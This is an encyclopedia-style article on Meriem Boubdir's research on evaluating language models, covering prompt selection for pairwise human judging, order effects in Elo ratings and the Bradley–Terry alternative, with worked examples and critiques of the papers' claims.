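# Meriem Boubdir: career and research on evaluating language models

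## Career, co-authors and the public record

Meriem Boubdir is a machine-learning researcher who works on evaluating large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's answers. Boubdir has three known papers, all co-authored. Two, from 2023, list the affiliation Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), the non-profit research lab of the AI company Cohere. The third, from 2025, came out of the chip maker NVIDIA.

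All three papers are about whether a test of a language model can be trusted. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to pick out the prompts on which two models differ most, so that the people comparing the answers waste fewer votes. The same five authors then found, in *Elo Uncovered* (2023), that the chess-style ratings many developers compute from such votes can rank two closely matched models differently depending on the order in which the votes are counted. At NVIDIA, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) built CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), a method for estimating whether a model was trained on a test's questions or very similar text, which they describe in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*.

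### Why people compare two answers at a time

A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam but has much more trouble judging a summary or a turn in a conversation, because many quite different answers may be good. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and Boubdir and colleagues call them poor indicators of human judgment. Two answers can share most of their words and differ in meaning, or share hardly any and be equally good, so developers ask people to judge them.

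Researchers could ask people to score a model's answer out of ten, but one person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five. Pairwise comparison is more common. A person sees two models' answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, and its usual defence is that people judge more consistently when they only have to choose which of two things they prefer.

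*Which Prompts* gives two examples that show when this works. One prompt asks for a sentence containing the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table". The first model writes that a man sits at a table in a kitchen, the second that the kitchen sits at the table, and the choice is easy. Another prompt asks for "jump", "pool" and "swimsuit". One model describes a girl in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, and the other writes that jumping into a swimming pool without a swimsuit is a bad idea. Both sentences are fine, and the comparison ends in a tie.

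Boubdir and colleagues count a tie when the votes split equally between the two models, or when the human judges choose "both good" or "both bad". A tie takes as much paid human time as a clear verdict but provides little evidence of which model is stronger.

The simplest way to summarize votes between two models is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. With many models, there are too many pairs to test. Ten models make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, and each pair needs its own batch of votes. Boubdir and colleagues say developers turned to Elo ratings because of this growth. Elo is a chess system for ranking players who may never have met.

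An Elo rating is a score that changes after every match. The winner takes points from the loser, and the less expected the win, the more points it takes. The gap between two ratings also predicts the result of a match, so a player rated 1800 is a ten-to-one favourite against a player rated 1400. When language models are rated this way, each prompt is a match and a human judges the result. A new model can then be ranked after matches against only some of the others.

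*Elo Uncovered* starts from a mismatch between rating chess players and rating language models. A chess player improves and declines, so it makes sense for the rating to follow the latest results, but a language model with fixed weights is exactly as good when the last vote is cast as it was at the first.

### Cohere For AI and its Scholars Program

Cohere For AI was still a young lab when these papers came out, and it had deliberately recruited people from outside the usual research careers. On 22 September 2022, Cohere (2022) announced a Scholars Program for "a class of emerging talent" who would work alongside its researchers. Cohere explained in the press release, which Datanami ran as *Cohere For AI Announces ML Scholars Program* (2022), that few places let newcomers work on current problems in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech), and fewer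 still give them the means to run large experiments.

Cohere described the programme as a full-time, paid, remote-first position, intended to be open to new researchers anywhere in the world. Applicants needed no research experience and did not have to propose a project, since the lab matched each scholar to a project and mentors. In a later version of the programme page, *Charting new paths*, Cohere says it is particularly interested in strong engineers with few or no published papers. According to the same page, applications open each August and scholars start in January, which puts the first cohort in 2023.

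In *Cohere For AI Scholars Program*, a message to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, Hooker (2023) invited applications for the second cohort until 11 September and called the scheme "an alternative point of entry into NLP research".

It is unclear whether Boubdir was one of the scholars. Boubdir's earliest known first-author papers, from October and November 2023, would fit the first cohort, but they would fit a junior staff post just as well. The papers list Boubdir's affiliation only as "Cohere For AI". Cohere's pages about the programme name few scholars, and Boubdir is not among them.

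### The co-authors

Sara Hooker led the lab at the time of both 2023 papers. Hooker had earlier built large systems at Google DeepMind and held the title of Vice-President of Research at Cohere, according to the World Economic Forum's short profile *Sara Hooker*. Hooker has since left and is now co-founder and chief executive of Adaption, which works on efficient, adaptable AI systems.

Marzieh Fadaee joined Hooker's team as a senior research scientist in January 2023, according to the dated news list on Fadaee's website. Fadaee had previously earned a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam and worked as research lead at Zeta Alpha Vector on better ways to discover and organise knowledge. Some of Fadaee's other papers cover topics close to those of the two with Boubdir. One from 2020 concerned the volatility of machine translation models. Another, which a workshop accepted in September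 2023, studied how to prune training data for language models. *Which Prompts*, six weeks later, addressed a similar problem with test data, namely which examples are worth a person's time. When Hooker left, Cohere promoted Fadaee to head of the lab, as BetaKit reported in *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*.

Beyza Ermis was also at Cohere For AI. The reference list of *Elo Uncovered* includes another 2023 paper by Ermis, Hooker and two others, on the problems with measuring toxic language using outside services whose workings researchers cannot inspect. Like *Elo Uncovered*, it is about unreliable measuring tools. The papers list Edward Kim's affiliation as Cohere, the parent company, but give no job title.

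Boubdir is the first author and Kim the second on both papers. Hooker and Fadaee hold the last two places, with Hooker last on *Which Prompts* and Fadaee last on *Elo Uncovered*. In machine learning, the last author is usually the person who supervised the work. If the papers follow that custom, the two senior researchers supervised one each.

None of the four appears on the NVIDIA paper. Michał Zawalski is its first author, followed by Boubdir, Klaudia Bałazy, Besmira Nushi and Pablo Ribalta.

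### The publications in order

| Date | Publication | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2023 | *Which Prompts*, preprint | Fadaee |
| 29 November 2023 | *Elo Uncovered*, preprint | Boubdir and colleagues |
| December 2023 | *Elo Uncovered*, GEM workshop, Singapore | Boubdir and colleagues |
| 11 December 2024 | *Elo Uncovered*, poster at NeurIPS, Vancouver | Boubdir and colleagues |
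| October 2025 | CoDeC, preprint | *Meriem Boubdir*, a bibliography on csauthors.net |
| 2026 | CoDeC, conference paper at ICLR | Zawalski and colleagues |

*Elo Uncovered* took the longest route to publication. GEM, a workshop on generating text and evaluating its quality, had accepted the paper by 5 November 2023, more than three weeks before the preprint went up. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted it in September 2024. The workshop abstract presents practical findings, such as that ratings stabilise after averaging over a hundred or more random orderings of the same votes. The preprint and the NeurIPS version instead organise the same material around two properties that any ranking method should have: reliability and transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C).

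The two Cohere papers also share a set of human votes. Much of *Elo Uncovered* uses simulated votes, but for its tests on real ones, Boubdir and colleagues reused the votes they had collected for *Which Prompts*. A weakness in those votes would therefore affect both papers.

*Which Prompts* seems to have stayed a preprint. The csauthors.net bibliography lists it only as a preprint and credits Boubdir with "at least 3 papers between 2023 and 2025".

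CoDeC has seen more practical use. Its code is in NVIDIA's public repository for NeMo Evaluator, the company's software for testing models. The preprint mentions scores for more than 40 recent models, and the running table that Zawalski and colleagues keep on the project's website now covers more than 60.

It is hard to tell from these dates how long Boubdir stayed at Cohere For AI. The NeurIPS paper and slides still listed that affiliation in December 2024, but authors commonly keep the affiliation under which they did the work, and most of this work was complete a year earlier. Boubdir could have moved to NVIDIA at any point between the end of 2023 and October 2025. In the CoDeC paper, Zawalski and colleagues attach the note "Work done while at NVIDIA" only to Bałazy's name, so Boubdir was presumably still at the company when the ICLR version came out.

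### Gaps in the record

Searches by name have not found Boubdir's education, a job title at either organisation, the date of the move, or any role or paper after CoDeC.

No known talk, interview or post gives Boubdir's individual views on AI safety or governance, though one may well exist. The only known views are in joint papers, which are technical work on measurement and mention safety only in passing. The clearest remark is in *Which Prompts*, where Boubdir and colleagues warn that people who judge models for safety may have to read highly toxic material, which can do them lasting psychological harm. They list this harm, along with the money and expert time that human evaluation requires, among the reasons to ask people for fewer judgments.

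*Elo Uncovered* comes closest to discussing wider consequences. It raises the concern that rankings built on Elo ratings influence what researchers work on and which models people use. It also notes that developers can use the same ratings in training, to rank a model's outputs and teach it which ones people prefer. An unreliable rating could then affect how the next model behaves, as well as the current one's place on a leaderboard.

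## Choosing which prompts people should judge

Two models can answer thousands of prompts cheaply, but a team can afford to have people judge only a fraction of the answers, and it usually picks that fraction at random. In *Which Prompts*, Boubdir and colleagues instead prioritize the pairs of answers most likely to produce a clear preference.

### The procedure

1. Both models answer every prompt in the pool.
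2. For each answer, the team records the token probabilities, meaning the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote it.
3. A formula turns the two lists of probabilities into a single score.
4. The team sorts the prompts by score, highest first.
5. People judge the pairs from the top of the list until the budget runs out.

Boubdir and colleagues tried two formulas for the third step. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the probabilities that model A gave to the tokens of its own answer, and b₁, b₂, b₃ the probabilities that model B gave to the tokens of its answer. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is

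KL = Σ aᵢ · log(aᵢ / bᵢ)

and cross-entropy, a close relative, is

CE = −Σ aᵢ · log(bᵢ)

To compute KL divergence, they first divide each probability by the sum of its list, so that each list adds up to 1. Suppose model A wrote three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and model B wrote three with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Token | A | B | A, normalised | B, normalised | Contribution to KL |
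|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.500 | −0.135 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.163 |

With natural logarithms, the contributions add up to about 0.072. Swapping the two models gives about 0.070, because KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Cross-entropy, computed on the original probabilities, is about 1.39. The method uses these numbers only to rank prompts, so none of them means much alone.

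Models from different families tend to produce probabilities in different ranges. When comparing two such models, Boubdir and colleagues first rescaled every probability by subtracting the smallest value from either model and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest values.

### The prompts, the models and the judges

The pool held 400 prompts, 100 from each of four datasets. For Soda, a set of everyday conversations, the model had to write the next turn. For CommonGen, it had to write a sentence using a given set of words. For CommonsenseQA, it received a question with the correct answer and had to explain why that answer was right. For AdversarialQA, it had to find a fact in a passage to answer a question written to mislead.

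Boubdir and colleagues compared four pairs of models. Two pairs each had a larger and a smaller model from the same family, Flan-T5 (11 and 3 billion parameters) and Dolly-v2 (12 and 7 billion). The other two matched the larger Flan-T5 against the larger Dolly-v2, and MPT-7B-instruct against Falcon-7B-instruct. MPT did so badly on Soda and AdversarialQA that the team dropped both datasets from that comparison, which left about 200 prompts.

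Up to ten people took part in each experiment. The two answers appeared in random order, in case someone tended to favour the first. The judges were instructed to consider first whether an answer followed the prompt, then its grammar, then whether it made sense. They could consider personal taste only after that. The judges agreed with one another about 70% of the time.

Boubdir and colleagues combined the judges' votes using soft voting, which averages their choices instead of counting a majority. They called a result a tie when the averages were too close, with a threshold of 0.2 for models of the same family and 0.1 for models of different families. If ten people split six to four, for example, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, which differ by exactly the 0.2 threshold. They chose the two values after looking at how much the judges disagreed in each experiment. This is a weakness because they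 also measured success by the number of ties, and a wider threshold creates more ties for the sorting to avoid.

### How far ties fell

The table shows the change in ties among the top 20% of sorted prompts, compared with the average of 100 random orderings.

| Models compared | KL divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11B and 3B | −54.64% | −51.15% |
| Dolly-v2, 12B and 7B | −22.36% | −6.83% |
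| Flan-T5 11B and Dolly-v2 12B | +1.4% | −9.85% |

These are relative changes, so if 40 of 100 randomly chosen prompts end in a tie, a cut of 54.64% leaves about 18 ties. The "up to 54%" in the paper's abstract is the best result in the table. The reduction for the Dolly pair, also from a single family, was less than half as large. For MPT and Falcon, Boubdir and colleagues report that ties fell most at the 20% mark and that KL divergence did better than cross-entropy, but they give no percentages.

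Sorting moves ties down the list without removing any from the full set of prompts, so the benefit depends on where the team stops. For the Flan pair, KL divergence cut ties by 57.81% over the first 5% of prompts (only 20 prompts) and by 48.72% over the first half. Cross-entropy started lower, at 29.68%, but had caught up by the 30% mark. A team would have to choose between the two formulas before seeing any votes, and the experiments don't establish a dependable rule for choosing. KL divergence did better in three comparisons and was slightly worse than random in the fourth.

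Boubdir and colleagues expected smaller gains in comparisons between models from different families. Models with different training write differently, so people find it easier to choose between them and there are fewer ties to avoid. They argue that comparisons within a family matter more in practice, because developers mostly compare versions of their own model. The wider tie threshold may account for part of the difference.

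When prompts were sorted by either formula, Elo ratings from the top 20 to 30% put the two models in the same order as ratings from all the votes. When prompts were in random order, ratings from 30% of the votes still reversed that order in both same-family pairs, although the two Dolly models finished so close together that it is doubtful whether either was better.

All six models date from 2022 or 2023 and are very small by current standards. When asked for a sentence with "groom", "cake", "cut" and "bride", one Dolly model wrote that a cutting is a Buddhist alms ceremony. Failures like this make it easy for people to choose between responses, so the percentages are best read as a record of how the method did in 2023, and they don't predict how many ties a team would avoid with today's models.

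### What the score measures

KL divergence normally compares two distributions over the same set of outcomes, such as two forecasts of tomorrow's weather. Here, the fifth number in one list may belong to the word "table" and the fifth number in the other to "sits". The formula therefore compares how each model's confidence rose and fell as it wrote, without accounting for what the words mean.

Normalising also discards the overall level of confidence. A model with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 is half as confident at every step as one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the KL divergence between them is zero. Two models can also write the same sentence and have a divergence above zero, because one gave some of the words a higher probability than the other did.

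The score placed some of the sample pairs in the paper's appendix well. Two Flan models both wrote "A man sits in the backseat of a car", and that pair was in the bottom fifth. Other placements are harder to defend. In one top-fifth pair, one model described a man riding a cart down a road, and the other described a man riding a horse and cart down a road. In a bottom-fifth pair, the question was what post-war Warsaw was short of because it lacked land. One model answered "flats" and the other "new houses", which the passage supports better.

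One of the Dolly samples looks like a clerical error. The second answer to a question about low wages is identical to an answer to a different prompt, about a Canadian police officer on the subway. The mix-up probably happened when someone put the appendix together. If it was also in the data, the judges would have had an easy choice.

So the score works only to the extent that different patterns of confidence go along with differences in quality that people notice. They evidently did in the Flan experiment, but the weaker results elsewhere suggest the link isn't reliable. The method also requires token probabilities, which a team may not be able to get for a model available only through a company's online service.

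### Why a sorted sample can exaggerate the gap

Suppose that on 100 prompts model A wins 15, model B wins 5 and the other 80 are ties. If the sorting worked perfectly and the budget covered 20 judgments, people would see only the 20 decisive prompts. A would still come out ahead, but its win rate would be 75% instead of 15%, and its lead over B would be 50 percentage points instead of 10.

In *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (2024), Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues found this bias in their own similar method, DiffUse. It converts each answer into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), subtracts one model's vector from the other's, groups the differences into clusters and picks one prompt from each cluster for judging. Across 666 pairs of models, DiffUse needed up to 75% fewer judgments than random choice to find the better model, but it overstated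 the winner's lead, especially with few judgments. The bias is part of why the method works, because when two answers differ a lot in meaning, the better one is more likely to come from the model that is better overall. These tests used automatic scores instead of human judges, so the savings with people could be different.

DiffUse saved the fewest judgments where the models were nearly equal. In one version of the test, the team kept adding judgments until the result looked reliable, up to a limit of 200. On questions about stories, DiffUse stopped after an average of 29 judgments and random selection after 119. On a set of trivia questions where most models were close, the averages were 189 and 192, and more than nine in ten runs ended without a winner under either method. This complicates the case for using Boubdir and colleagues' method on versions of the same model, because a team that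 avoids ties gets more clear votes but still needs many of them if they split almost evenly.

Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour some prompts and introduce bias. It may leave out prompts that help to establish the best and worst a model can do, such as tasks on which both models fail. They reply that the method sets the order of annotation within a budget and should not be used to decide which samples to exclude. That is sensible advice, but the lowest-ranked prompts are still excluded once the budget runs out, and their own conclusion describes the benefit as the "early elimination" of prompts that lead to ties. A team that also wants to know the size of the gap between the two models could set aside part of its budget for a random sample of prompts.

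### Later methods

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, ran a much broader test, using human scores that earlier projects had collected for machine translations and summaries. They compared several methods of selecting items against random selection. One method picked items on which the models' outputs were least alike. This is close to the idea behind *Which Prompts*, but the method compared the texts themselves. Another picked items on which an automatic quality score ranked the models in much the same order as it did over the whole test.

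Random choice did nearly as well as the main alternatives at ranking the models. On the translation data, small random samples agreed with the full human results 91.6% of the time, on a measure that also accounts for how certain each ranking is. The main alternatives scored between 92.6 and 93.4%. Even so, the best of them needed only about 70% as many items as random choice to do equally well. (The abstract gives the 70% figure relative to the entire test set, but the experiments compare it with random samples.) The selected samples were worse for estimating the models' actual scores, with an average error between 0.028 and 0.055, compared with 0.008 for random choice.

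Zouhar and colleagues also point out that judging fewer items doesn't always take less work. Some translations took under ten seconds to judge and others more than three minutes, and those that were hard for the models tended to take people longer. *Which Prompts* counts judgments but doesn't report how long they took, so the share of time saved could be larger or smaller than the share of judgments saved.

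Several methods since *Which Prompts* have replaced token probabilities with a comparison of what the answers mean. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, picked the prompts on which two models' answers were least similar in meaning. They penalized prompts that resembled ones already chosen, because otherwise people might keep seeing the same kind of failure. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had found a similar problem when they skipped the clustering and took the largest differences, which gave inconsistent results. *Which Prompts* takes prompts in ranked order, with no such safeguard. Feng and colleagues note that even with the penalty, some pairs of very different answers end in ties.

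In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) describe SELECT-LLM, a method for finding the best of many models. It keeps a running estimate of how likely each model is to be the best. At each step, it picks the prompt on which the leading candidates' answers differ most, gets the correct answer from a person and updates the estimate. *Which Prompts* sorts the prompts only once and doesn't use early votes to revise the order. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, SELECT-LLM found the best model with up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative, and all it needs from the models is the text of their answers. But the test covered tasks in which a program can score an answer against a reference, so the result doesn't show how many annotations the method would save when people vote on which answer they prefer.

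*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) addresses the case where prompts arrive one at a time and can't be sorted in advance. More elaborate selection methods don't always help. In a test on audio models, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found that methods that learned from one group of models which items to pick did worse on new models than simpler methods, possibly because they had fitted the first group too closely.

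Other recent work uses selection to check the automatic systems that increasingly replace human judges. *Metric Match* (2026) selects texts for people to score to measure how closely an AI judge agrees with them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies the approach of Feng and colleagues to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers can also divide the work between people and machines. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Angelopoulos and colleagues that decides when to use a strong but expensive rater and when a weaker, cheaper one is enough.

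## Turning human votes into Elo ratings

Once people have judged the prompts, a team has to turn their votes into a ranking. In 2023, many developers used Elo ratings for this.

### The two formulas

Before a match, Elo predicts the result from the two current ratings, R_A and R_B. Model A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is A's predicted chance of winning, which is 0.5 when the ratings are equal. After the match, A's rating becomes

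R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K is the K-factor, the constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. In chess, K is usually 16 for masters and 32 for novices.

On their conference poster, Boubdir and colleagues give the example of a player rated 1950 who loses to one rated 2000. The loser drops to 1943 and the winner rises to 2007, which matches a K of 16. If the lower-rated player had won, each rating would have changed by about 9 points instead of 7, because that result was less expected.

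### Which votes count most

Suppose models A and B both start at 1400, K is 16, and each wins one of two matches against the other. If A wins first, it rises to 1408 and B falls to 1392. A is now a slight favourite, with an expected score of 0.523, so B gains 8.4 points instead of 8 for winning the second match. A finishes at 1399.6 and B at 1400.4. If B wins first and A second, the final ratings swap, so the order of the same two votes determines which model ranks higher.

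In both the 2023 and 2024 versions of *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir and colleagues say that a model that does well on the first prompts may gain an advantage from "the cumulative effect of its early success". In the example, however, the model that won last finished ahead. The same would happen more clearly in a longer run. If A won 500 matches in a row and B then won 500, A would lead by about 780 points at the halfway mark, but B would erase that lead in only about 30 wins and finish far ahead.

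This happens because a model with a higher rating gains fewer points from a win and loses more from a loss. For two evenly matched models at K = 16, each match removes nearly 5% of the rating gap built up by earlier matches, so a result loses half its influence after about 15 more matches. With a smaller K, results keep their influence longer (losing half after about 240 matches at K = 1), but later results still count for more. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, which launched the best-known public leaderboard for language models, also describes standard Elo as giving recent games more weight. Boubdir and colleagues are therefore right that order matters, but wrong about whether earlier or later results have more influence.

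### Simulated votes

To measure the effect, Boubdir and colleagues simulated matches between models A and B, fixing A's probability of winning at values from 0.51 to 0.9. They generated 1,000 results for each probability, then shuffled them into as many as 10,000 orders. Both models started at 1400 each time. In a second experiment, they varied K from 1 to 64 and compared the ratings from a single order with ratings averaged over 100 orders, a method called permutation averaging.

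Boubdir and colleagues found that ratings were stable when one model's chance of beating the other was 0.6 or more. When that chance was near 0.5 and they used only one match order, the two models' ratings kept crossing, and a high K-factor made this worse. The average ratings settled once they had used about 100 different match orders.

The formulas show roughly why. At K = 16, the rating gap between two closely matched models has a standard deviation of about 53 points across different orderings of the votes. The table compares that variation with the gap that each win probability implies.

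| A's chance of winning | Implied gap in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 70 |

When two models' ratings differ by only 7 points, a single ordering of the matches ranks them correctly little more often than a coin toss would. Even when the stronger model's win probability is 0.60, about one ordering in ten would leave the weaker model ahead at K = 16, so "stable" slightly overstates the result unless K is smaller. Averaging over 100 orderings reduces the variation to about 5 points. That is small enough to rank a model that wins 55% of its matches, but still large compared with the 7-point gap for one that wins 51%.

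Elo is only useful for comparing three or more models, because with two, counting the wins gives the same result with much less work.

### Three models and transitivity

Boubdir and colleagues next simulated three models, with A better than B and B better than C. A played B and B played C, but A never played C. They wanted to know whether Elo would still rank the three correctly. These are the ratings, averaged over 100 match orders and rounded to whole points.

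| Chance that A beats B, and B beats C | K = 1: A, B, C | K = 16: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75 | 1529, 1410, 1261 | 1585, 1406, 1209 |
| 0.75, 0.51 | 1496, 1343, 1361 | 1526, 1341, 1333 |
| 0.51, 0.75 | 1434, 1454, 1312 | 1460, 1453, 1287 |
| 0.54, 0.51 | 1420, 1393, 1387 | 1432, 1393, 1375 |

From these results they conclude that transitivity "is not guaranteed", but transitivity here only requires A to finish above C, which it does in every row. A also finishes above C in all eight single-order results, although once by only a point. The only mistakes are in the order of neighbouring models. At K = 1, C finishes above B in the second row and B above A in the third, and in both cases the two models are nearly equal. Four of the eight single-order results also put neighbours in the wrong order.

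The table shows that Elo can misplace models that are almost equal. The experiment couldn't have found a real failure of transitivity, because C would have had to beat A directly and the two were never compared. Elo also gives each model a single number, so its rankings are always transitive.

The errors at K = 1 arise because ratings change too slowly, which is a separate problem from the wobble. In the second row, B loses three matches in four to A, and its rating drops quickly. C is about as good as B, so their ratings should end up close together, but C only plays B, and at K = 1 its rating moves too slowly to get there. The win probabilities imply final ratings of about 1530, 1339 and 1332 for A, B and C. The average ratings nearly reach these values at K = 16, but at K = 1 they are still moving towards them from 1400. Shuffling the matches again doesn't help, because the ratings stop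 short in much the same way in every order.

### Tests on real votes

For the 2023 version, Boubdir and colleagues reused the human votes from *Which Prompts* and left out the ties. The larger Flan-T5 beat the larger Dolly in 79% of the remaining comparisons and beat the smaller Flan-T5 in 64%. The smaller Dolly beat the larger one in 51%. The Flan models kept the same ranking at every setting. The Dolly models swapped places when the ratings came from a single ordering of the votes, but their ranking was stable with 100 orderings and a fairly small K.

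The NeurIPS version replaces these with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Boubdir and colleagues again dropped the ties. They chose ten pairs of models with at least 300 votes each and sampled 300 votes from each pair, keeping the original win rates. Claude 1 had beaten Claude 2.1 in 59% of 471 votes, and it stayed ahead across the settings. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 were almost level, and with only one ordering of the votes, their ranking changed from one setting to another. When Claude 2.1 was added to make a three-way ranking, the ratings of the close models still crossed, but ratings didn't cross in another trio with wider gaps.

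In both versions, Boubdir and colleagues treat a ranking as correct if it agrees with the recorded win rate, which is a doubtful standard for the closest pairs. The March version of GPT-4 won 165 votes and the June version 159. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly four times in five. The Dolly result came from at most 400 votes, and with 400 votes a 51% win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Neither result establishes which model is better, so a rating that changes with the order of the votes is a fair sign that the models are too close to separate.

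The same problem affects the simulations. A model with a true win probability of 0.51 will lose the majority of 1,000 matches about a quarter of the time. Permutation averaging would then consistently rank the wrong model higher, because it reuses the same results. It removes the error caused by the order of the votes but not the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of votes. If a model won 51% of its matches, a team would need about 9,600 decisive votes to rule out an even contest at the usual 95% confidence level.

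### The guidelines

The advice at the end of *Elo Uncovered* comes to four steps.

1. Shuffle the votes into at least 100 orders, compute the ratings for each and take the average.
2. If the models have similar win rates, use a small K to limit the swings.
3. If one model is clearly better, use a larger K so that the ratings separate sooner.
4. Don't assume that transitivity holds, especially when the models are close or some pairs have no votes.

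The first step is sound and easy, because a computer can shuffle the existing votes without anyone collecting more. The second and third are harder to apply. A team usually computes ratings to find out which models are close, and a leaderboard with both close and distant models would need two values of K. The table of three models also contradicts the second step, since the near-equal neighbours were ranked wrongly at K = 1 and correctly at K = 16 once the ratings were averaged. Boubdir and colleagues note that K = 1 may be too slow, but they don't change the guideline. A small K is safer with a single order, provided there are enough matches for the ratings to move away from their starting values, but a moderate K does better with many orders.

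The standard errors in *Elo Uncovered* measure only how much the average rating would change with different shuffles of the votes, so a team should also report a margin of error based on the number of votes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

If order shouldn't matter, a team can choose a method that ignores it. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each model a strength s and assumes that

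P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, it should win three matches in four. If B is also three times as strong as C, A is nine times as strong as C and should win nine in ten. When ratings are defined as 400 × log₁₀(s), where s is strength, the formula becomes Elo's expected score. The two systems therefore make the same prediction from the same ratings, but they calculate those ratings differently.

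Elo adjusts the ratings after every match. Bradley–Terry takes all the results together and looks for the strengths that make them most likely. To do this, it multiplies the probabilities of all the results that occurred:

L = ∏ (s_i / (s_i + s_j))^(w_ij)

Here w_ij is the number of times model i beat model j. A computer adjusts the strengths to maximize L. The order of multiplication doesn't change a product, so the ratings depend only on how many times each model beat each of the others. In the two-match example, A and B each have one win, so they get equal ratings whoever won first. This method also doesn't require choosing a K.

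Chatbot Arena moved to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, eight days after the *Elo Uncovered* preprint appeared. LMSYS had noticed the swings in its Elo ratings when it launched the site, and was already averaging them across 1,000 orders of the votes. It mentions that Cohere's researchers had observed the same swings and links to *Elo Uncovered*, but says it switched because it had the full history of votes and most of the models didn't change. The new ratings were very close to the averaged Elo ratings, and the rankings were almost identical. This supports the first guideline, but also means that a team with all its votes can skip the shuffling. The NeurIPS version of *Elo Uncovered* came out a year later and still doesn't compare Elo with Bradley–Terry.

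The switch also gave LMSYS better margins of error. LMSYS drew random samples from the votes, with some votes appearing more than once and others not at all, and recomputed the ratings for each sample. The spread of these ratings showed how much the ranking depended on which votes LMSYS had collected, a sampling error that shuffling the votes does not capture.

### What Bradley–Terry leaves unsolved

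The basic model doesn't account for ties, which make up a notable share of human votes. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, while Boubdir and colleagues dropped ties and left them for future work. The choice can greatly affect the ratings. If A wins 12 comparisons, B wins 8 and 80 are ties, dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Counting them as half-wins gives A a win rate of 52% and a lead of 14 points. Statisticians have extended the model to treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability, which neither method does, so that a large number of ties is evidence that two language models are close in strength.

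A single rating per model, whether it comes from Elo or Bradley–Terry, can't represent cyclic preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same rating and wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair.

The model also doesn't adjust for how the votes were collected. In December 2023, LMSYS rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. That 49-point gap implies that the older version should win 57% of the time, but it won only 51% of the 324 direct votes in the data that Boubdir and colleagues later used. LMSYS had suggested that the site's users might have changed between the two periods, or that the older version might have benefited from never being compared with newer models. The direct votes are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to check indirect rankings against direct comparisons.

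According to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers there found Bradley–Terry accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Elo depended heavily on its settings. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent rankings.

Even with a very large number of votes, a model's first place may not be secure. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* describes a method for finding the votes that most affect a Bradley–Terry ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. These were the most influential votes the method could find, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect.

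Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Hooker, Fadaee and Ermis are among the authors, but Boubdir is not. Some of the authors had submitted Cohere's models to the site. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that picking the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, an advantage that fades as new votes arrive.

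### How arenas compute ratings in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still uses the Bradley–Terry model for its vote-based rankings. The company says in its *FAQ* that it chose the model partly because it is easy to extend, for example to adjust for the style of an answer. Design Arena, another site that ranks AI models by blind votes, also uses Bradley–Terry.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several fixes to how Arena handles votes and calculates ratings. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to matches between models that appear often, so that popular models don't dominate the ranking. It now computes margins of error with a formula instead of repeated sampling. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal.

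In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry calculation for each bias. It leaves out these comparisons when the user skips the vote, so this part of the data contains no ties.

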